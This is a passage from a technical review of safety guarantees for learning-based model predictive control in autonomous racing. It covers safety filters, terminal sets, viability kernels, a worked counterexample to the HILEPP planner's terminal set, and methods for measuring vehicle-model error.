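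There is a bound that restores the guarantee here too. Let $x^+$ be the real next state, and suppose the designer knows that the trusted model $F$ is never wrong by more than $w$. If the policy's model $F_a$ always stays within $\rho$ of the trusted one, then

$$\|x^+-F_a(x,u)\|\le\|x^+-F(x,u)\|+\|F(x,u)-F_a(x,u)\|\le w+\rho.$$

A planner that allows for an error of $w+\rho$ at every step is therefore safe with any model the policy may choose, but it needs a wider margin. The system can apply the same test to updates while the car is learning on the track, accepting a new model only if it stays within $\rho$ of the trusted one. Checking a new model against recorded driving data also helps, but it can't show how the model will perform in situations missing from the data.

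A designer can also avoid the problem by making two predictions for the same controls, using the learned model to compute the cost and the trusted model to enforce the constraints. The feasible set then no longer depends on the policy, so the original proof applies, although the solver has more to compute.

### Mapping the policy's output onto reachable targets

Richter and colleagues propose a way to guarantee that a feasible plan remains. The policy sets a target that the plan must reach exactly. This extra condition can only remove plans from the feasible set, so any plan that meets it also satisfies the original constraints. An unreachable target would leave no feasible plan, so a mapping between the network and the planner keeps the target within reach.

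1. The network outputs a point in a fixed box, with every coordinate between −1 and 1.
2. The algorithm finds a point well inside the set $\mathcal{P}(x)$ of targets that are reachable from the current state $x$.
3. It works out how far the network's point lies along the line from the centre of the box to the edge, as a fraction.
4. It moves the same fraction of the way from the interior point to the edge of $\mathcal{P}(x)$, in the corresponding direction, and passes the result to the planner.

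For example, suppose the target is the speed of HILEPP's ego vehicle one second from now. From 20 m/s, full braking leads to about 2.8 m/s and full power to about 28.6 m/s, again ignoring resistance. The middle of this range is 15.7 m/s, so an output of 0.5 sets a target of about 22 m/s, halfway between the middle and the top. Outputs and reachable speeds correspond one to one. With an ordinary cost-based target, the policy may instead waste training on many different outputs whose targets are all out of reach and lead to much the same plan.

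The mapping requires $\mathcal{P}(x)$ to be convex and bounded, with a nonempty interior. Richter and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{P}(x)$ has these properties if the constraints are jointly convex in the plan and the target, the equations of motion are linear, and a few technical conditions hold. The guarantee covers only the current step, so later steps still need a terminal set.

The method was tested on a table tennis robot with eight joints. Every 32 ms, the policy sets a target position and speed for each joint, and the planner computes a smooth motion to that target. Simulations compared the mapping with four alternatives, with five training runs per method. The statistical comparison for the main experiment excluded one alternative because it returned fewer than half the balls in three of its runs. The mapping produced significantly more returned balls, more topspin and faster shots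 than the remaining three, but no significant difference in backspin or aim. One of those three gave the policy the same kind of targets but only penalised the distance to them. The mapping's advantage over the other methods grew when the policy made decisions a quarter as often. Computing the mapping and solving the planning problem together took an average of 25 microseconds per joint. The physical robot has beaten professional players in official matches.

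A racing planner can't adopt this method unchanged, because HILEPP's model is nonlinear and the free space around an opponent is not convex. A car can pass on the left or the right but not through the middle. Richter and colleagues leave such choices to the policy, including how to avoid the table and the robot's own links, so their guarantee doesn't cover obstacle avoidance. In racing, the guarantee would then omit the most important constraint. A planner might divide the track into convex regions, one for each side of the opponent, but it would still need a simpler model or a new proof.

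### Learning behind a safety filter

A policy trained without a filter may stop making progress once a designer adds one. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car that could park in any of four places, with a separately trained SAC policy for each. In half of their 100 test cases, a wall blocked the side the combined policy initially preferred. A filter that tracked only the preferred route kept the car safe, but with a 2 s horizon the car never reached a parking place in those 50 cases. A filter that considered all four routes at once succeeded in 99 of the 100 cases and had no collisions.

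Jun and Joa also bound how much reward a filter can cost. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward and $J(\tilde\pi)$ the expected reward after filtering, then

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge J(\pi)-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar\delta}.$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the most that a single action can differ in value from the policy's average, and $\bar\delta$ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions with and without the filter. The bound is rarely informative because the loss can never exceed $A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, and for $\gamma=0.99$ the bound improves on that only if $\bar\delta$ is below about 0.00005. The divergence is infinite if the policy draws actions from a continuous range and the filter moves many of them to exactly the same control.

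Training with the filter switched on gives the policy a chance to adapt, but the learning algorithm must then keep track of two actions: the one the policy proposed and the one the car carried out. Mixing them up can bias the gradient, the estimate of how the policy's parameters should change. Suppose a policy draws $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $m=0$ and standard deviation 1, and the filter replaces every positive $a$ with zero. Let the reward be the executed action plus 2. Raising $m$ increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.5, and a standard policy gradient gives exactly this value on average if it uses the proposed action:

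$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-m)\,(\min(a,0)+2)\big]=0.5.$$

If the algorithm uses the executed action $\min(a,0)$ instead of $a$ in the first bracket, the result is about −0.3, and training would then push $m$ in the wrong direction.

Recording the proposed action removes this bias, but the policy may still learn slowly. All positive proposals in the example have the same effect, so the reward does not show which is closest to being safe. HILEPP avoids the mix-up because its policy outputs targets rather than controls, and the algorithm treats the planner as part of the simulator.

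*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfect safety filter does not limit how good the final policy can be, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. The proof starts from the largest control invariant set, here the largest set of states from which some choice of controls can always prevent failure. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in this set. A perfect filter $\phi$ always returns a safe action and leaves every safe action the policy proposes unchanged.

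The proof rests on a simple comparison. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Since the filter returns only safe actions and can return any of them,

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{safe}}(s)}Q(s,a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains all actions and $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{safe}}(s)$ the safe ones. Choosing freely behind the filter is therefore as good as choosing the best safe action directly. A policy that is close to optimal behind the filter is equally close to the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place after training.

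The theorem also requires that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, the rewards and the system's behaviour don't change over time. A learning algorithm keeps any convergence guarantee it has without the filter, but the filter doesn't add one.

Predictive filters meet these conditions only in part. A finite horizon and a terminal set usually make the filter reject some safe actions, so training can do no better than the best policy the filter allows. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter also follows its previous plan when the solver finds no new one, so the same state and proposed action can lead to different controls. To apply the theorem, a designer would have to treat the stored plan as part of the state.

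Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot in two tasks, with five training runs per method. One filter simulated each proposal followed by a backup policy and accepted the proposal only if the robot could still come to a stop. It allowed no violations during training. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the comparison methods. With both filters, the final rewards matched or exceeded those of training without a filter.

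The obstacles in these tasks were stationary. In a race, the next state also depends on opponents' moves, so an action is safe in the theorem's sense only if the car can still avoid a crash after every move they might make.

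## Making a safe plan now imply a safe plan at the next step

A planner checks its constraints only up to the horizon, so a plan can satisfy them throughout and still end in a state with no safe continuation. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 m/s, can brake at up to 8 m/s², and has a barrier across the track just over 200 m ahead. After five seconds of full braking, it has covered 200 m and is still moving at 20 m/s, just short of the barrier. Every state in that five-second plan is valid because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 225 m to stop, so it can't avoid the barrier.

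A planner with a five-second horizon and no terminal constraint can drive into this trap even though every plan it makes is valid. To stop in time, the car must start braking at least 225 m before the barrier. If the objective rewards progress, the solver keeps the car at full speed past that point, because a plan that brakes later is also valid for five seconds. The constraints don't force the car to brake until about 0.4 s after that point, and soon afterwards no valid plan exists.

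*Path Planning and Control for Autonomous Racing* (Liniger, 2018) reports this effect in simulations of miniature race cars, with a planner that only required each plan to stay on the track. With the shortest of three horizons, the planner failed to find a valid plan nearly three times as often, and each time the car braked hard until a valid plan existed again.

A planner is recursively feasible if a feasible problem now implies a feasible problem at every later step. Designers usually obtain this property by making every plan end in a control invariant set, a set of states that the vehicle can always stay within by using admissible controls.

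### The proof for a fixed track and an exact model

Let $h$ be a terminal controller, a simple rule that picks a control for every state in the terminal set $\mathcal{S}^t$. The set is control invariant, and safe, if

$$x\in\mathcal{S}^t\;\Rightarrow\; x\in\mathcal{X},\quad h(x)\in\mathcal{U},\quad F(x,h(x))\in\mathcal{S}^t.$$

Suppose the solver has found a valid plan with controls $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$ and states $x_0^*,\dots,x_N^*$, and the car has applied $u_0^*$. For the next step, drop the first control and append the terminal controller's choice:

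$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde U&=\big(u_1^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*,\,h(x_N^*)\big),\\
\tilde X&=\big(x_1^*,\dots,x_N^*,\,F(x_N^*,h(x_N^*))\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

This candidate meets every constraint of the new problem:

- **Start.** A plan must begin at the car's current state. The candidate begins at $x_1^*=F(\hat x,u_0^*)$, and the car is in that state because the model is exact.
- **Motion.** Each state follows from the one before it through $F$, by construction.
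- **States.** The old plan already kept $x_1^*,\dots,x_{N-1}^*$ in $\mathcal{X}$, and $x_N^*$ lies in $\mathcal{S}^t$, which is part of $\mathcal{X}$.
- **Controls.** The old plan's controls are in $\mathcal{U}$, and so is $h(x_N^*)$.
- **End.** The last state is in $\mathcal{S}^t$ because the terminal controller never leaves that set.

So a valid plan exists at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) calls this the classical sliding-window technique.

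Only the check on the start compares the plan with the real car. If $F$ is wrong, the car isn't at $x_1^*$ and the rest of the old plan may no longer work, so planners that allow for model error need a modified proof. The check on the states assumes that $\mathcal{X}$ is the same at both steps, which is true of a fixed track. With moving opponents, $\mathcal{X}$ changes whenever the planner updates its predictions.

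The cost function doesn't appear in the proof, so a learned policy that only sets the cost can't break recursive feasibility. The solver can return a different plan from the candidate, but *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) still uses the candidate as the solver's first guess, which speeds up the calculation.

The argument holds only if the car starts with a valid plan. A car parked on the starting grid has one if the terminal set contains standstill.

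### Ending every plan at a standstill

The simplest control invariant set contains all the states in which the car stands still on the track. The terminal controller applies no force and doesn't turn the wheels. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) points out that many robots can reach a set of this kind just by slowing down.

This set needs no computation in advance, but every plan must have time to stop. A car that brakes at $b$ and plans $T$ seconds ahead therefore can't go faster than $bT$. With HILEPP's figures of about 17.2 m/s² and 5 s, that limit is 86 m/s, well above the car's top speed. With braking of 8 m/s² and the same horizon, the limit is 40 m/s, so the car in the barrier example could not have reached 60 m/s. With HILEPP's braking and a horizon of 1 s, the limit is 17 m/s.

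The standstill set also takes up much of each plan. At 60 m/s, the car would need at least 3.5 seconds of HILEPP's 5-second horizon for a full stop that it will almost never carry out. The cost function would include those seconds, and little of the horizon would be left for overtaking. A stationary car is also safe only on an empty track.

### A set around the centre line

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) wanted plans that could end with the car still at speed. In their filter's vehicle model, tyre forces level off as the tyres slip, which makes an invariant set much harder to find. They look for one around the states of a car that follows the centre line at constant speed.

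1. They choose 21 evenly spaced curvatures that cover the bends of the track, from the tightest left turn to the tightest right turn. For each they compute the steady state, meaning the heading, sideways speed, turning rate and commands with which the car keeps following the centre line.
2. They approximate the car's motion near each steady state by linear equations.
3. An optimisation program finds one linear feedback controller and one ellipsoid for all 21 cases. If $\bar x$ is the deviation from the steady state, the ellipsoid is $\{\bar x:\bar x^\top P\bar x\le 1\}$. The program makes it as large as possible while keeping it within the track and the actuator limits. It also requires $\bar x^\top P\bar x$ to shrink at each step by a set amount, which leaves room for the error of the linear equations.
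4. A second program goes back to the full nonlinear model and searches for a state and a curvature from which the car leaves the ellipsoid. If it finds one, the designer shrinks the ellipsoid and repeats the search.

Tearle and colleagues ran the search from 1,000 random starting points and found no escape. This is good evidence but not proof, because a numerical search on a nonlinear problem can miss the worst case.

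The result also requires constant curvature. Where a straight meets a bend, the steady state jumps, and a car just inside the ellipsoid for the straight may be outside the one for the bend. Tearle and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the set adequate in practice because the design is conservative elsewhere.

They tested the filter on a physical 1:28-scale car on an 80 cm wide track. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps ahead, about 0.75 s, while a motion-capture system measured the car's position. In the first experiment, a person drove with a joystick, normally at first and then deliberately failing to steer round corners or swerving at the wall. The filter hardly changed the normal driving, and it kept the car on the track for the whole lap shown in the paper.

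In the second experiment, a neural network learned to copy an MPC controller while driving the real car. At first the network tried to cut corners and the filter intervened often. After a few rounds of training it needed almost no major corrections. The MPC controller could label the recorded states offline with a longer horizon than it could use in real time, so the network had better plans to learn from.

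These experiments show that a predictive filter can run fast enough on a real car near its limits, and that a policy can learn behind it. They don't test the theorem, because Tearle and colleagues made both the track edge and the terminal set soft constraints so that the solver would always have an answer. The program that drove the car could therefore violate either constraint, with a penalty. The paper also doesn't report how often the car left the track over longer runs.

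### A precomputed lap

The whole track is usually known before a race, so a planner can compute a complete lap in advance. If the lap ends in the same state it started in, its states form a control invariant set, because from any of them the car can apply the lap's controls and keep repeating the lap indefinitely.

Vázquez, Brühlmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization-Based Hierarchical Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, computed such a lap for a full-size student race car in about 12 s. Using the set exactly would require every plan to end with the position, heading, speed and steering angle of some point on the lap. Solvers handle such a condition badly, and sometimes the car can't reach the lap within the horizon. Vázquez and colleagues therefore required only that the car's speed at the end of each plan not exceed the lap's speed at that point.

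With this speed limit, the controller could use a 1 s horizon instead of a 2 s one without losing time. Both versions took 21.67 s per lap in simulation. At a 2019 competition, the real car averaged 22.63 s over ten laps, 8% faster than the next car.

The speed limit doesn't make the planner recursively feasible, because a car at the right speed can still be in the wrong place or point in the wrong direction. Vázquez and colleagues say so in the body of the paper but describe safety as guaranteed in the abstract. Readers can check which claim holds by looking at the terminal constraint in the optimisation problem.

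### Viability kernels

The largest possible terminal set contains every state from which the car can stay on the track for ever. Mathematicians call it the viability kernel of the track. A simple procedure computes it in principle. Start with the set $K_0$ of all states on the track, and repeatedly discard the states from which every control leads outside the current set:

$$K_{n+1}=\{x\in K_n : F(x,u)\in K_n\ \text{for some}\ u\in\mathcal{U}\}.$$

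The states that remain after every round make up the kernel. A computer can only do this on a grid of states, and the rounding can make a state look viable when it isn't. In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) treat the rounding error as an opponent that always pushes the car in the worst direction. The resulting set, called the discriminating kernel, is smaller, but its guarantee also covers the states between the grid points.

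Liniger computed both kernels for cars 12 cm long on a track 37 cm wide. Only about 35% of the grid points on the track were in the viability kernel. The car in his planning model can't stop, so some of the other points would probably be viable under a more capable model. He then simulated 200 s of driving with each version of the planner.

| Planner | Mean lap time | Steps off the track, of 10,000 | Median planning time | Computation in advance |
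|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track edges only | 8.77 s | 10 | 43.7 ms | none |
| Viability kernel, coarse grid | 8.57 s | 0 | 0.9 ms | 5 hours |
| Viability kernel, fine grid | 8.39 s | 3 | 0.9 ms | 12 hours |
| Discriminating kernel, coarse grid | 8.60 s | 1 | 0.9 ms | 44 hours |
| Discriminating kernel, fine grid | 8.41 s | 6 | 1.0 ms | 110 hours |

The planners with a kernel drove round the track faster and computed their plans faster, because they stopped examining trajectories that were bound to leave the track. The drawback is the preparation the kernel requires. The fine grid also needs 4.4 GB of memory for a model with only four state variables, and each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points.

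The few remaining violations are consistent with the theory, which assumes an exact model. Liniger computed the kernels for a simplified planning model, while the simulated car followed a more detailed one. On real miniature cars, the two coarse-grid planners had 42 and 46 violations, even though he had moved the track edges inwards for safety. He attributes the increase mainly to a larger mismatch between the model and the car.

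The kernel is also valid for only one track layout. When Liniger added fixed obstacles, he had to compute it again, and for one layout the discriminating kernel was empty, partly because the model can't stop. Computing the kernel takes hours, so a planner can't repeat it during a race. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) says the remaining challenge is to build a valid terminal set for new surroundings while the robot is moving. According to *Policy Library CBF* (2026), practitioners often leave out the terminal set when it is hard to construct online, since MPC tends to work well without one.

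### Approximate and learned terminal sets

Researchers have tried to avoid the grid by approximating the kernel, often with a neural network. But a set can be very close to an invariant set without being invariant. If the approximate set includes even one state from which every control leads out of the set, the last check in the proof fails.

*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) and *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) both make this point, and both warn against the common remedy of softening the terminal constraint in the hope that the car will meet it again later. This lets the solver find a solution more often, but it guarantees neither safety nor recursive feasibility.

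*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) represents the largest invariant set with a function that is non-negative at every state in the set and negative everywhere else. In theory, requiring each plan to end at a state with a non-negative value ensures safety for any horizon length. In practice, the method requires the value to exceed a small positive threshold, to allow for errors in the computed function.

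Another option is to verify a safety filter after training it. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a filter without a model of the system, then search for its worst case over every state in a chosen safe set and every control that a policy might propose. If the filter never lets the next state leave the set, the set is invariant under the filter and the system stays safe. But this certificate covers only linear systems, and a racing car's equations of motion are nonlinear. The search also requires the system's equations of motion, although the training does not.

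### Where HILEPP's terminal set fails

Reiter and colleagues write that HILEPP's terminal set, which requires the vehicle to be parallel to the track and moving at no more than 15 m/s, is in theory not control invariant, though it performed well in practice. They give no example of a failure, but the parameters in the paper are enough to construct one.

The tightest bends on the simulated roads have a curvature of 0.04 per metre, which is a radius of 25 m at the centre line and 32 m at the outer edge. A car exactly on the outer edge and parallel to it, moving at 15 m/s with its wheels straight, is in the terminal set, which doesn't restrict the steering angle or the lateral position any further. To follow the edge, the car needs a steering angle of about 0.106 rad, and at 0.39 rad/s the wheels take 0.27 s to reach it.

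The car's best option is to steer inwards at the full rate and brake fully, since at a lower speed the wheels turn further for every metre travelled. Let $\beta$ be the angle by which the car points outwards from the edge, and $e$ its distance beyond the edge. Ignoring air and rolling resistance,

$$\dot v=-17.2,\qquad \dot\delta=0.39,\qquad \dot\beta\approx\frac{v}{32}-\frac{v\tan\delta}{3.4},\qquad \dot e=v\sin\beta.$$

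Integrating these equations gives the following positions.

| Time | Speed | Steering angle | Distance over the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.0 m/s | 0 rad | 0 cm |
| 0.10 s | 13.3 m/s | 0.04 rad | 3 cm |
| 0.27 s | 10.3 m/s | 0.11 rad | 13 cm |
| 0.50 s | 6.4 m/s | 0.20 rad | 22 cm |
| 0.87 s | 0 m/s | 0.30 rad | 24 cm |

The car comes to rest 24 cm outside the limit, so the terminal set contains a state with no safe continuation. Sideways acceleration stays below 3.5 m/s² throughout, so the steering rate causes the failure and more grip wouldn't prevent it. A lower terminal speed reduces the overshoot to about 8 cm at 10 m/s and less than 1 cm at 5 m/s, but only standstill removes it. HILEPP treats the track edge as a soft constraint, so its solver would still return a plan here.

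The terminal speed is a separate problem. Following this bend along the centre line at 15 m/s takes a sideways acceleration of $15^2\times0.04=9$ m/s², above the planner's cap of 8. At the outer edge it takes only 7 m/s², and at the inner edge 12.5. A terminal controller that only holds the speed would therefore not work, but this doesn't by itself prove that the set fails, because the car could still slow down.

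### Comparing the terminal sets

| Terminal set | Control invariant in its own model? | Cost in speed | Cost in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | Yes | Every plan needs time for a full stop | None |
| Ellipsoid of Tearle and colleagues | Where the curvature is constant, according to a numerical search | Plans must end near the centre line at a chosen speed | Two optimisation programs before driving |
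| Precomputed lap, met exactly | Yes | Plans must join that lap | About 12 s per track |
| Speed limit from the lap | No | The lap dictates where the car brakes | About 12 s per track |
| Viability kernel | Yes, apart from grid errors | The least possible | Hours to days per track, and gigabytes of memory |
| HILEPP's set | No | Plans must end parallel to the track at 15 m/s or less | None |

### What a longer horizon repairs

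If the terminal set is control invariant, lengthening the horizon gives some additional states a valid plan without removing the plan from any other state. This is because the terminal controller can extend any valid plan of $N$ steps to $N+1$ steps by adding one more control. A designer can therefore use a longer horizon to make up for a small terminal set, or shorten the horizon if the terminal set is large. In Liniger's simulations with the coarse viability kernel, going from two planning segments to three cut the lap time from 8.83 s to 8.57 s. A fourth segment saved only another 0.01 s and raised the median planning time from 0.9 ms to 17 ms.

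Reiter and colleagues write that the influence of the terminal set vanishes for long horizons. Despite the counterexample, there is a good argument for this in HILEPP's model on a fixed track. After each step, the car can follow its previously planned path more slowly. The model has no tyres, so the same steering angles produce the same path at any speed. The slower car needs a lower steering rate and less sideways acceleration, and it stays just as far from the track edges, so no constraint becomes harder to meet.

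Full braking from top speed takes 3.5 s and the old plan still covers 4.9 s, so the car can't be braking fully throughout that plan. It can therefore slow down just enough to reach the old endpoint 0.1 s later, parallel to the track and still within 15 m/s. This is a valid plan for the next step, and the car can repeat the manoeuvre as long as necessary, so it never has to drive on from the bad end state. The argument is exact in continuous time, but HILEPP holds each command for 0.1 s, so the car could retrace the old path only approximately.

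The argument would fail with a horizon of 1 s, because a car at 32 m/s would have to brake fully for the whole second to slow to 15 m/s and could not brake harder to delay its arrival. It would need a different line through the bend, and there might not be one.

A longer horizon doesn't help if the prediction is wrong. The argument for HILEPP no longer holds once opponents are on the track, because a car that arrives later may find an opponent in its way. The argument also depends on the car braking at 17.2 m/s² without using any of the grip needed for steering. If the real tyres allow only 8 m/s², stopping from 60 m/s takes 7.5 s, and a 5 s horizon is long enough only at speeds up to about 40 m/s.

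## Measuring how far the vehicle model is wrong

How far a real car strays from its plan depends on what the vehicle model leaves out and on how hard the car is driven. Designers know most of the omissions in advance, but they have to measure the resulting errors on the car.

### What the usual models leave out

Most planners for cars use one of four models. The simplest treats the car as a point mass that can accelerate in any direction up to a grip limit. A single-track model merges the two wheels of each axle into one, as on a bicycle. Its kinematic version, which HILEPP uses, ignores side slip, the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it moves. The dynamic version calculates side slip and the resulting tyre forces, using either a linear or a nonlinear tyre model. *A Tricycle Model to Accurately Control an Autonomous Racecar with Locked Differential* (2023) also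 lists double-track and multi-body models, which are more detailed but slower to compute.

| Model | Main omissions | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass with a grip limit | Heading, steering, side slip, load transfer | Quick changes of direction, which take a real car time |
| Kinematic single-track | Side slip, tyre forces, load transfer | Bends at more than about 10 m/s, for the family car below |
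| Dynamic single-track, linear tyres | The levelling-off of tyre force, load transfer | Above 3–5 m/s² in a passenger car |
| Dynamic single-track, nonlinear tyres | Differences between left and right wheels, and often the grip shared by braking and cornering | Near the limit of grip |

None of the four models includes delays in the brakes, engine and steering, or changes in road friction, unless the designer adds them. *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing* (Wischnewski, 2023) gives the range for linear tyres and puts the full acceleration potential of a passenger car at about 8–10 m/s².

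The effect of side slip grows quickly with speed. For a small steering angle $\delta$, the kinematic model predicts a bend of radius $l/\delta$. With linear tyres, the radius in a steady bend is

$$R=\frac{l+Kv^2}{\delta},\qquad K=\frac{m}{l}\left(\frac{l_r}{C_f}-\frac{l_f}{C_r}\right),$$

where $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and $C_f$ and $C_r$ are the sideways forces the axles produce per radian of slip. Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, give all these parameters for a Nissan Leaf, and they yield a $K$ of about 0.0063 s²/m. The car's bend is therefore 6% wider than the kinematic model predicts at 5 m/s, 23% wider at 10 m/s and 93% wider at 20 m/s.

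Suppose a planner uses the kinematic model to steer this car around a bend of 200 m radius at 28 m/s. It commands 0.0135 rad of steering, but the car follows a bend of about 570 m radius and is 1.3 m wide of the plan after one second. The missing side slip matters less in HILEPP than in a planner that commands the steering directly, because a tracking controller could correct the error by steering more. However, no controller can make the car follow a plan that needs more grip than the tyres have.

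Aertssen and colleagues compared the three single-track models with recorded drives of the Leaf, at up to 16 m/s and about 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Every 0.1 s they started a new 5 s prediction from the measured state. HILEPP uses the same time step and horizon. In bends, the kinematic model's average position error was about three times that of the dynamic models. Modelling the tyres as nonlinear improved the predictions only slightly at these accelerations. The models received the car's measured changes of speed as an input, so the test doesn't show how well they would predict braking.

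Load transfer matters most when a car brakes and corners at the same time. On the Leaf's figures, braking at 8 m/s² takes about 31% of the load off the rear axle. The rear tyres then have less sideways grip, and the car may spin on a path that is safe according to the kinematic model.

A more detailed model is not always more accurate, because it needs tyre parameters that change with temperature, wear and the track surface. Wischnewski found that a state estimator based on a point mass had less systematic error than one based on a nonlinear single-track model, though its estimates were noisier. His controller also planned with a point mass, and the car reached 265 km/h in a two-car race at Las Vegas. Fast control loops below the planner corrected the car's acceleration, and the planner applied a combined limit to braking and cornering.

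### Braking and cornering on HILEPP's figures

In HILEPP's model, the car brakes at up to 17.2 m/s² and so stops from 60 m/s in about 104 m. Without downforce, tyres with a friction coefficient of 1 deliver only 9.8 m/s², and the car needs $60^2/(2\times9.8)\approx184$ m, ignoring air and rolling resistance. If a plan starts braking 104 m before an obstacle, a car without downforce hits it at about 39 m/s, or 142 km/h, even though the solver has found a valid plan. Brakes that take 0.1 s to respond add 6 m to the stopping distance.

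The planner's separate limits also allow 17.2 m/s² of braking together with 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a total of

$$\sqrt{17.2^2+8^2}\approx19\text{ m/s}^2.$$

A common approximation for the grip that braking and cornering share is the friction ellipse,

$$\left(\frac{a_x}{a_{x,\max}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{a_y}{a_{y,\max}}\right)^2\le1,$$

where $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the accelerations along and across the car. If the two maxima are equal, the ellipse is a friction circle. On a circle of 9.8 m/s², a car cornering at 8 m/s² has only 5.7 m/s² left for braking, a third of what HILEPP's plan may demand. Even if both of HILEPP's limits were correct on their own, an ellipse through them would leave no braking at all at 8 m/s² of cornering. Minimising travel time favours plans with this error, because a car that can brake fully in the bend can start braking later. Other racing planners avoid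 it. The MPC controller in *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024) includes a friction ellipse as well as aerodynamic effects and load transfer.

Downforce changes these figures because a racing car's wings press it onto the road with a force that grows with the square of its speed. Wischnewski reports accelerations of up to 21 m/s² at Las Vegas, and the team behind the tricycle model reached 25 m/s² sideways on oval tracks. A braking limit of 17.2 m/s² may therefore be realistic for some cars at top speed, but the extra grip decreases as the car slows down. Reiter and colleagues leave downforce out of HILEPP's model and keep both limits constant.

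Suppose the available braking is $g+cv^2$, with $g=9.8$ m/s² and $c$ chosen so that the car can brake at exactly 17.2 m/s² at 60 m/s. The stopping distance is then

$$\int_0^{60}\frac{v\,dv}{g+cv^2}=\frac{1}{2c}\ln\left(1+\frac{60^2c}{g}\right)\approx137\text{ m}.$$

This is still about 30% longer than the model's 104 m, although the model's limit is correct at the moment the car starts to brake.

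### Measuring the error on recorded drives

A residual is the difference between what the car did and what the model predicted. For a recorded drive with states $x_k$ and commands $u_k$, the residuals after one step and after $j$ steps are

$$r_k=x_{k+1}-F(x_k,u_k),\qquad r_k^{(j)}=x_{k+j}-F^j(x_k;u_k,\dots,u_{k+j-1}),$$

where $F^j$ means applying the model $j$ times without correcting it from the measurements in between. A designer can measure the model error as follows.

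1. Record the states, commands and plans during drives that cover the full range of speeds and accelerations the planner may use.
2. Compute the one-step residuals and sort them by speed, braking and sideways acceleration. For each combination, note the largest residual and the number of samples. A combination without samples has no measured bound.
3. Compute the multi-step residuals up to the full horizon, and split the position error into a part along the car's direction of travel and a part across it. Errors along the road reduce the gap to the car ahead, while sideways errors bring the car closer to the track edge.
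4. Let the car follow a fixed plan on an empty track with its tracking controller switched on, and compare the states it reaches with the planned ones.

Multi-step residuals are necessary because small errors can grow quickly. If the model predicts braking at 17.2 m/s² and the car brakes at 9.8 m/s², the predicted and actual positions differ by only 3.7 cm after 0.1 s, but by 3.7 m after one second and 33 m after three. Adding up the ten one-step position errors over the first second would give only 37 cm, because each one-step prediction starts again from the correct speed. Aertssen and colleagues average the error over each 5 s prediction, which is useful for comparing models, but a safety margin has to cover the largest error at each time.

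The last step captures errors that the first three miss, because HILEPP's tracking controller chooses its own commands. The relevant error is

$$d_k^{(j)}=x_{k+j}-x^*_{j|k},$$

where $x^*_{j|k}$ is the state that the plan made at step $k$ contains for $j$ steps later. In normal driving a new plan arrives before the car has followed much of the old one, so the designer has to switch off replanning for this test. It matters particularly for a safety filter, whose backup plan may have to work for several seconds without a replacement.

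*RACER* (2026) reports tracking error on a four-legged robot with wheels. The planner uses a simple model whose inputs are forward speed and turning rate, and a controller trained by RL follows those commands. The controller was accurate at low speed, but its tracking error grew with speed and with changes in the turning rate. A planner that did not correct for this error performed worse in fast corners.

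Some residuals come from the instruments. At 75 m/s a car covers 0.75 m in 10 ms, so a position message that arrives 10 ms late can look like a large model error. Wischnewski found systematic sideways residuals at Indianapolis when the estimator used an inaccurate map of the track's banking. Aertssen and colleagues took their reference measurements with a satellite and inertial system accurate to about 1 cm.

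Sorting the residuals by position on the track also helps, because an average over the whole lap could hide local errors. *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) describes a full-size car that drove part of the Yas Marina circuit in a time within about 2% of a former Formula 1 driver's in the same car. The controller's model left out turbocharger delay, which caused a speed error at the exit of the first corner. It also left out the road's height profile, and a bump at the apex of a corner pushed the car off the planned line.

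### Why gentle driving gives too small a bound

If the recorded drives cover a set $D$ of states and controls, the largest one-step residual is

$$w_D=\max_{(x,u)\in D}\|f(x,u)-F(x,u)\|,$$

where $f$ is the car's real behaviour. This number is a bound for $D$ only. Even a learned policy that sets only the planner's cost can lead the car to speeds and accelerations outside $D$. Training tends to do exactly that when the reward favours speed and overtaking.

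The shape of the tyre force curve makes this dangerous. Suppose a linear model predicts a sideways acceleration $s$, but the car reaches $9\tanh(s/9)$ m/s², which levels off at 9. Doubling the predicted acceleration from 4 to 8 m/s² then makes the error nearly seven times as large, increasing it from 0.24 to 1.6 m/s².

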